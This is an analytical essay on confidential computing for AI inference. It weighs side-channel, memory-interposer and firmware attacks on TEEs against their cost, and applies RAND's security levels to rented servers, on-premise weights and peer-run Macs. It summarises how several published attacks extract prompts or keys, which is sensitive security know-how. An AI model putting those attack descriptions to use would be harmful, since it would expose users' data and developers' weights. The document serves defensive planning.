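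According to SC Media's summary of a report by The Register, a high-severity protocol vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, affects Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a product for running confidential workloads, and Private Processing, Meta's system for using AI on WhatsApp messages. SC Media does not report that anyone diverted a real user's messages. A working group at the IETF, which sets internet standards, is adding formal verification, a mathematical check of a protocol's security, to its work on attested connections.

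### Attacks that leave no log

A lack of known attacks, which operators sometimes cite as a sign of safety, is weak evidence if attacks could have gone undetected. Schwarzl and Pedersen, for example, say that Cloudflare found no indication in three years that anyone had exploited the weakness in Workers. But Cloudflare's detector missed the researchers' own attack, so it could have missed others. The finding is stronger evidence if Cloudflare also searched other records, but Schwarzl and Pedersen do not describe the search.

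Hertogh and colleagues developed and ran their exploit on Google's and Amazon's clouds over several months, and both companies said their monitoring had never detected it. Google had been monitoring for some kinds of L1TF attack since 2018.

Security logs normally record events such as logins, opened files and refused requests. A program that times its own memory reads causes none of these. An interposer can record traffic on a memory bus without running any software on the server, although the attacker may need software to prepare the machine. Kernel-level attacks are somewhat easier to notice, because the intruder may have to log in, load a module or crash something. An intruder who controls the kernel can delete local evidence, but not logs that the server has already sent elsewhere.

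If operators rarely notice an attack, the absence of reports is weak evidence of how often attacks happen. For example, if operators noticed one attack in 20, there would be a 77% chance that five attacks would all go unnoticed. This detection rate is invented, but the real rate for side channels could be lower, given that two large cloud providers missed months of activity.

Attackers can also get the same data more easily by tricking an employee into revealing a password, finding an API key in published code, or exploiting an ordinary bug in the service's website. VUSec acknowledges that speculative attacks require expert knowledge, leak data slowly and unreliably, and work only on a processor that the attacker shares with the victim. Few criminals would choose such an attack if a stolen password were enough. A lack of known cases may therefore mean only that other defences are weaker,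 and side channels could become more attractive as operators improve those defences.

These attacks also become easier after researchers publish them. Hertogh and colleagues released their exploit code with instructions, so a later attacker would only have to find a provider with affected processors and an unpatched hypervisor.

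## Countermeasures, their cost, and the risk operators accept

An operator has to choose defences without knowing how often these attacks will occur, because logs rarely record them. Each countermeasure stops only some attackers. Using dedicated machines, for instance, excludes co-tenants but does not reduce the operator's own access.

| Countermeasure | Attacks it addresses | Cost | What remains |
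|---|---|---|---|
| Patches and predictor flushes | Speculative execution; bugs in kernels, drivers and firmware | Staff time, restarts, slower code after each flush | Unknown bugs; leaks that need no speculation; anyone entitled to use ring 0 |
| Single-tenant machines | Side channels and Rowhammer from co-tenants | Capacity that other customers would have used | The operator; untrusted code the customer runs |
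| TEEs | Direct memory reading by a hostile kernel or hypervisor | 4–8% of throughput on an H100; 1–7.5% on a B300 | Side channels, interposers, flaws in the TEE's firmware |
| Cryptographic memory integrity | Altered ciphertext | Space and time for a tag on each piece of data | Old data put back with its old tag; passive recording |
| Boot-time interposer detection | Interposers that disturb addresses or signals at start-up | Slower start-up | Interposers that stay inactive until later |
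| Tamper-evident hardware | Opening a server in transit or in the rack | Special cases, inspections, replacing suspect machines | Dishonest inspectors; software attacks |
| Site access controls | Physical attacks by outsiders and lone insiders | Guards, secure buildings, slower repairs | Collusion; an operator or government that orders the attack |
| Attestation tied to a known location | Attestation keys stolen from machines elsewhere | A register of approved machines | An interposer on an approved machine |

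Predictor flushes slow a machine more when it switches between programs often. An inference server that spends most of its time in one process, waiting for the GPU, should therefore slow down less than a host running dozens of small virtual machines. The operator would have to measure the slowdown on its own workload.

Start-up is a good time to look for an interposer, because anyone who fits one under a memory module normally has to switch the server off first. The checks that vendors added after BadRAM look for duplicate addresses at start-up, so Battering RAM evades them by keeping its interposer inactive until start-up is over. Measuring the electrical delay of each memory line might reveal an inactive interposer, since the extra circuit lengthens the path, but the check would have to distinguish that delay from normal variation between modules. It would also need to run in code the operator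 cannot replace and put its result in the attestation report, because a dishonest operator could otherwise ignore it.

An ordinary attestation report does not include the processor's location. To link reports to a site, the operator can list the identity of each processor as it enters a guarded building, and the customer's software can reject reports from any processor not on the list. A key stolen from a server outside the building will then fail this check, because that server's processor was never listed. But the customer cannot tell from the list whether anyone has opened or moved a server since the operator registered it, so the operator still needs to control access to the site.

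### What a TEE costs

In published benchmarks, running inference in a TEE slows it by a few per cent. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports 4–8% lower throughput for Llama 2 7B on an H100 in confidential mode, using a machine rented from Microsoft Azure. The loss fell from about 7.5% to 4.4% with larger batches and longer inputs. Much of the overhead comes from encrypting transfers and starting each piece of work on the GPU, so it takes up a smaller share of the total time when each piece is larger.

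NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of normal performance on Blackwell in confidential mode. In its own tests of a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on B300 GPUs, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 combinations of input length and number of simultaneous requests. Only two combinations reached 98% of normal throughput, and the average loss was about 3.9%, so about 4% is a fairer planning figure than 2%. NVIDIA also tuned the serving software for confidential mode, so an operator with older software might lose more.

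Both tests compared one virtual machine with another, so they left out the overhead of virtualization itself. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that overhead as 1.8% to 5.4% on Intel servers without GPUs. In the same paper, when a model was too big for one processor, running it across two under Intel TDX raised the overhead to between 12% and 24%. Separate confidential H100 machines could exchange data at only about 3 GB a second, compared with 40 GB without confidential mode, so the 4–8% figure doesn't apply to a model that needs several H100s.

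The same paper found that confidential GPUs could cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU running under TDX when handling one or a few requests at a time. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests. Intel supported the research, which is a reason to check the price comparison independently, though this support doesn't obviously affect the GPU benchmark.

None of these figures includes a defence against side channels. An oblivious tokenizer would increase them, and so would delaying every answer until a fixed time has passed. Operators cannot rely on the chip to provide these defences. AMD, for example, has only left open the option of covering side channels in later versions of SEV-SNP. Google and CISPA researchers, who built the SNPeek tool for tracing confidential VMs on AMD processors, consider software-only fixes insufficient. SNPeek can record which 4 KB page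 and which 64-byte cache line a program used. On chips that let the host read ciphertext, it can also record which 16-byte block changed, even if the program uses constant-time code.

### Making a stolen server less useful

Some designers assume that an attack will eventually succeed and try to limit what the attacker gets. Apple does this in Private Cloud Compute and also inspects the hardware. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again using independent records while a third-party observer monitors the process. Apple then issues a certificate for keys rooted in that server's Secure Enclave. A user's device will not send data to a server that lacks a valid certificate.

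These steps make it harder to plant an interposer during manufacture or delivery. They also tie attestation to a register of inspected machines, so a server that an outsider set up would not qualify. Customers have to rely on Apple's inspections. Apple's audit report, *SOC 3* (2026), offers some evidence for them.

Target diffusion, which keeps the sender's identity out of the routing, limits the damage if an attacker gets past the inspections. The user's device attaches a single-use credential to each request. Apple signs the credential without seeing its final form, so it proves that the request is legitimate without identifying the sender. Apple's load balancer chooses the small group of servers that can decrypt each request. It receives no information identifying the sender, so it cannot steer a particular person's requests to a compromised server. Outsiders can also test its choices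 statistically for bias.

Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 10,000 servers and that 50 of them, chosen at random, can decrypt each request. One compromised server could then decrypt at most 0.5% of requests, but if a user sent 20 requests, there would be about a one in ten chance that it could decrypt at least one. Target diffusion therefore makes it hard to spy on a particular person, but it protects daily users much less. The text of a prompt may also identify its author even if the network doesn't.

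For its servers in Google's data centres, Apple keeps an append-only public record of the hardware in use. It holds the attested keys in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input, so a malicious request that breaks into the inference software does not immediately reach them. Apple also restarts shared inference software frequently, which limits how long an intruder can stay in it.

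Operators can also limit the damage from a stolen key by replacing keys frequently. If a service changes its private key every hour, a thief can impersonate it for at most an hour before having to steal the next key. L1TF Reloaded spent most of its time finding the key, so an attacker who already knew where to look could copy each new key in under half an hour and use it for the rest of the hour. Frequent replacement helps even less against TEE.fail, which can recover a key from a single signing operation.

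### Tinfoil's measures against side channels

Tinfoil, which sells inference inside confidential VMs, has published an unusually specific list of side-channel defences. According to *What About Side-Channels?* (Drean, 2025; updated May 2026), Tinfoil uses dedicated machines and never lets customers run their own code on them. Programs that should be isolated from each other never share a CPU core, even at different times. These measures deny customers the position they would need to launch a Spectre attack.

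Tinfoil also adds its own signature to the chip's attestation. An attacker who extracts an Intel or AMD key from another machine would therefore still need Tinfoil's key to impersonate Tinfoil. The company regularly replaces its TLS keys, which Drean identifies as the main remaining target.

He is more confident about prompts. He argues that an attacker needs thousands of measurements to extract anything meaningful from a request, so limiting the rate of requests and discarding each one afterwards makes theft extremely difficult. Many attacks on cryptographic keys do need that many measurements. But TDXRay needed only one recording of each prompt on Intel processors, so rate limits would not stop an attacker who controlled the hypervisor.

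Drean acknowledges that Tinfoil could attack its own customers this way. He suggests attesting the host's software as well as the confidential VM's, which would remove most opportunities to do so. Apple has taken a similar approach on Google Cloud by opening the host's software to inspection. Tinfoil's customers are well protected from each other, but until Tinfoil does the same, they have to trust the company not to run measuring tools on the host.

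### Where RAND's security levels require these defences

RAND (2024) defines each of its five security levels for model weights by the attacker that a system should withstand. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Physical and side-channel measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's ordinary building security |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Guarded data centres; restricted and logged visits |
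| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Frequent searches for intruders; routine searches for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Confidential computing; protection from eavesdropping and simple attacks on electromagnetic emissions; no personal devices near the servers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Added noise and delays; constant inference time; supervised access for everyone; rigorous device inspections |

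RAND's security levels include physical security from low on the scale, but dedicated side-channel defences only at the top two levels. RAND based the levels largely on interviews with experts, whose opinions on the feasibility of side-channel attacks differed widely. The experts agreed much more on confidential computing, which they considered an important next step, although RAND judged it not ready for production in mid-2024.

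Cheap interposers have since weakened the case for leaving TEE-specific physical protection until SL4. An insider is an SL3 attacker and could install DDRop's interposer in minutes. An operator that relies on TEEs at SL3 should therefore search inside its servers for unauthorised devices, because a search of the room would miss a circuit hidden under a memory module.

At SL4, RAND also asks for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system, which could slow the theft of weights even after an attacker controls the kernel. If the limit were set at 2 MB a second because a service needed that much to send text to its users, a thief who took over the whole connection would need nearly six days to export a one-terabyte model. The limit would not stop someone from carrying a copy out of the building on a disk. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others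 thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

No 2025 or 2026 document in this line of work replaces RAND's security levels for model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) creates a parallel set of five levels for research secrets, which people can give away in a conversation. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI developers and government security specialists, builds more directly on the original levels. In March it published a preliminary draft of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the draft concentrates on work that takes years, such as new buildings and changes to chips.

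The draft calls for rooms that block radio emissions, filtered power supplies that prevent anyone from analysing electricity use, and shielded racks for the servers that hold the most sensitive weights. At least two authorised people must be present in these areas. The draft also calls for accelerators that resist tampering and control access to their own memory. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation depends on a TEE in the CPU, and TEE.fail exploited that dependence.

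The draft covers a network with no outside connection, on which developers train models and use them internally. RAND exempts models in production from complete isolation and calls for research into specialised hardware that could protect them. Neither document therefore gives the operator of a public inference service a finished design for SL5, which RAND says is not currently achievable.

### The case for accepting the risk

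Most operators accept some of these risks because other attacks are easier. Drean attributes most breaches to phishing, unpatched software and exposed credentials.

That is a good argument about what to fix first, but a weaker one for ignoring the rest, because RAND found that protection against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Also, if a confidential VM stops an administrator from reading memory directly, a side channel may be the easiest route left.

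Operators also argue that few people have the access these attacks require, since an attacker has to get onto the same machine, control its hypervisor or reach its memory modules. This is a good reason to worry less about anonymous criminals on the internet, but it hardly applies to a cloud provider or the owner of a home server, who already has that access. A better measure of the risk is how many people with access have a reason to attack, which a customer can sometimes estimate from who runs the service.

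The best reason to accept the remaining risk is that imperfect TEEs are still useful. Without one, an intruder who takes over the host can read every prompt. As Drean emphasises, a TEE means the same intruder still needs a further attack that works on a busy machine and escapes notice. This is a large improvement, and it reduces throughput by about 4%. The fact that someone with an interposer can defeat TEEs is not a good reason to reject them. But this argument supports only a modest promise, such as "harder for us to read", whereas many services promise that they cannot read prompts at all.

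### The case against accepting it

Chipmakers exclude the operator's physical access from their threat models. This matters little to customers who trust the operator and fear only other tenants, but that access is the main risk for those who want private inference because they distrust the operator. A service can add controls outside the chip, as Apple does with its inspections and relay. A customer can choose an operator with less reason to attack, or run the model on their own hardware. If neither is possible, they should assume that the operator can read the data.

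Attacks have also become much cheaper, as the interposer experiments showed. Equipment is only a small part of the cost of a first attack, because the attacker also has to pay for development and reach the server without being caught. But RAND warns that an organisation that already has the capability can use it repeatedly at much lower cost, so the total development budget is a poor guide to the cost of the next attack.

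The fall in prices therefore matters most for people who already have access, such as an owner with a server at home. It makes little difference to a criminal who would still have to break into a guarded building.

Operators should also reconsider their decisions when the evidence changes. In October 2025, for example, TEE.fail showed that the new interposer attacks work on DDR5 as well as DDR4. New attacks can appear faster than operators can replace hardware, so an operator that accepts a physical risk should decide in advance what it would do if an attack became practical, such as moving its most sensitive work to another site.

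Accepting the risk is reasonable if everyone able to carry out the attack is someone the customer would trust with the data anyway, or if the attack would cost more than the data is worth to the attacker. Whether either condition holds varies across three common deployments.

### Private prompts on a rented server

Suppose a medical practice rents a GPU server from a large cloud provider and uses an open model to summarise patients' records. The weights are public, but the prompts, outputs and keys need protection. The most likely attacker is a remote criminal who steals a password or exploits an unpatched program. A co-tenant is less likely, and a dishonest employee of the provider is less likely still, though an employee might have much better access.

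The practice should start with strong login security and prompt updates. It should then rent a whole machine, run the model in a confidential VM, and refuse attestation reports that show old firmware. Any tool that runs model-written code should be on a separate machine. These measures prevent most co-tenant attacks and stop an ordinary intruder on the host from reading memory directly.

The provider could still trace the tokenizer, fit an interposer or delay a firmware update that the customer doesn't know to ask for. A government might also compel it to attack. The practice can reasonably accept these risks for routine records if it trusts the provider and has a contract that penalizes misuse. It should not send records that the provider or its government has a particular reason to want. For those records, ANSSI's advice to use dedicated hardware in a building the customer controls is worth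 the inconvenience.

### Proprietary weights at a customer's site

A model company may send its weights to a bank that wants to keep all its data in its own building. The company's likely attacker is then the bank or a bank employee with access to the racks. The bank's prompts are relatively safe, because the bank controls the machine that processes them.

Model theft offers a much larger potential gain. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, while an interposer costs at most about $1,000. A thief with forged attestation could get the key to the whole model, and would need to succeed only once because the company cannot recall a stolen copy. Watermarks might help the company prove the theft later, but *Confidential LLM Inference* notes that such methods detect theft rather than prevent it.

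A confidential VM is not enough to protect a company's most valuable model at a site the company does not control. The company could supply its own sealed servers, release keys only to processors it registered before delivery, and fit a switch that erases the keys if someone opens the case. It could also send its own staff to inspect the machines. These measures would make theft slower and easier to prove, though a well-equipped laboratory might still defeat them.

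If losing a model would be disastrous, the defensible decision is for the company to keep it in its own data centre and serve it to the bank remotely. The company can send the bank an older or smaller model if it could survive the loss and has an enforceable contract. If the bank refuses remote service, the company has to decide whether the sale is worth the risk of losing the model, because no current TEE eliminates that risk.

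### Prompts on a stranger's Mac

On services such as Umbra and Darkbloom, the likely attacker is the Mac's owner, who would want the prompts and outputs. The services' defences discourage casual snooping but do not stop an owner with a working kernel exploit, who does not need an interposer.

Sending requests to random machines makes it harder to spy on a chosen user, but it gives less protection against an owner who will read anyone's prompts. If 1% of the Macs had hostile owners, a user who sent 100 requests to Macs chosen at random would have a 63% chance of reaching at least one hostile owner. A model normally needs the earlier messages to continue a conversation, so sending each turn to a different Mac would show the accumulated text to another owner each time. Keeping the conversation on one Mac exposes it to fewer people, although a hostile owner would then get all of it.

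A user should send only prompts they would be willing to show a stranger, such as questions about public documents or programming exercises that contain no credentials. Medical records, passwords and unpublished business plans belong on the user's own computer or with an operator that has more to lose from exposing them. The service should require its strongest hardware checks by default and remove Macs that lack the latest security update. It can reasonably say that it makes prompts difficult for the Macs' owners to read.
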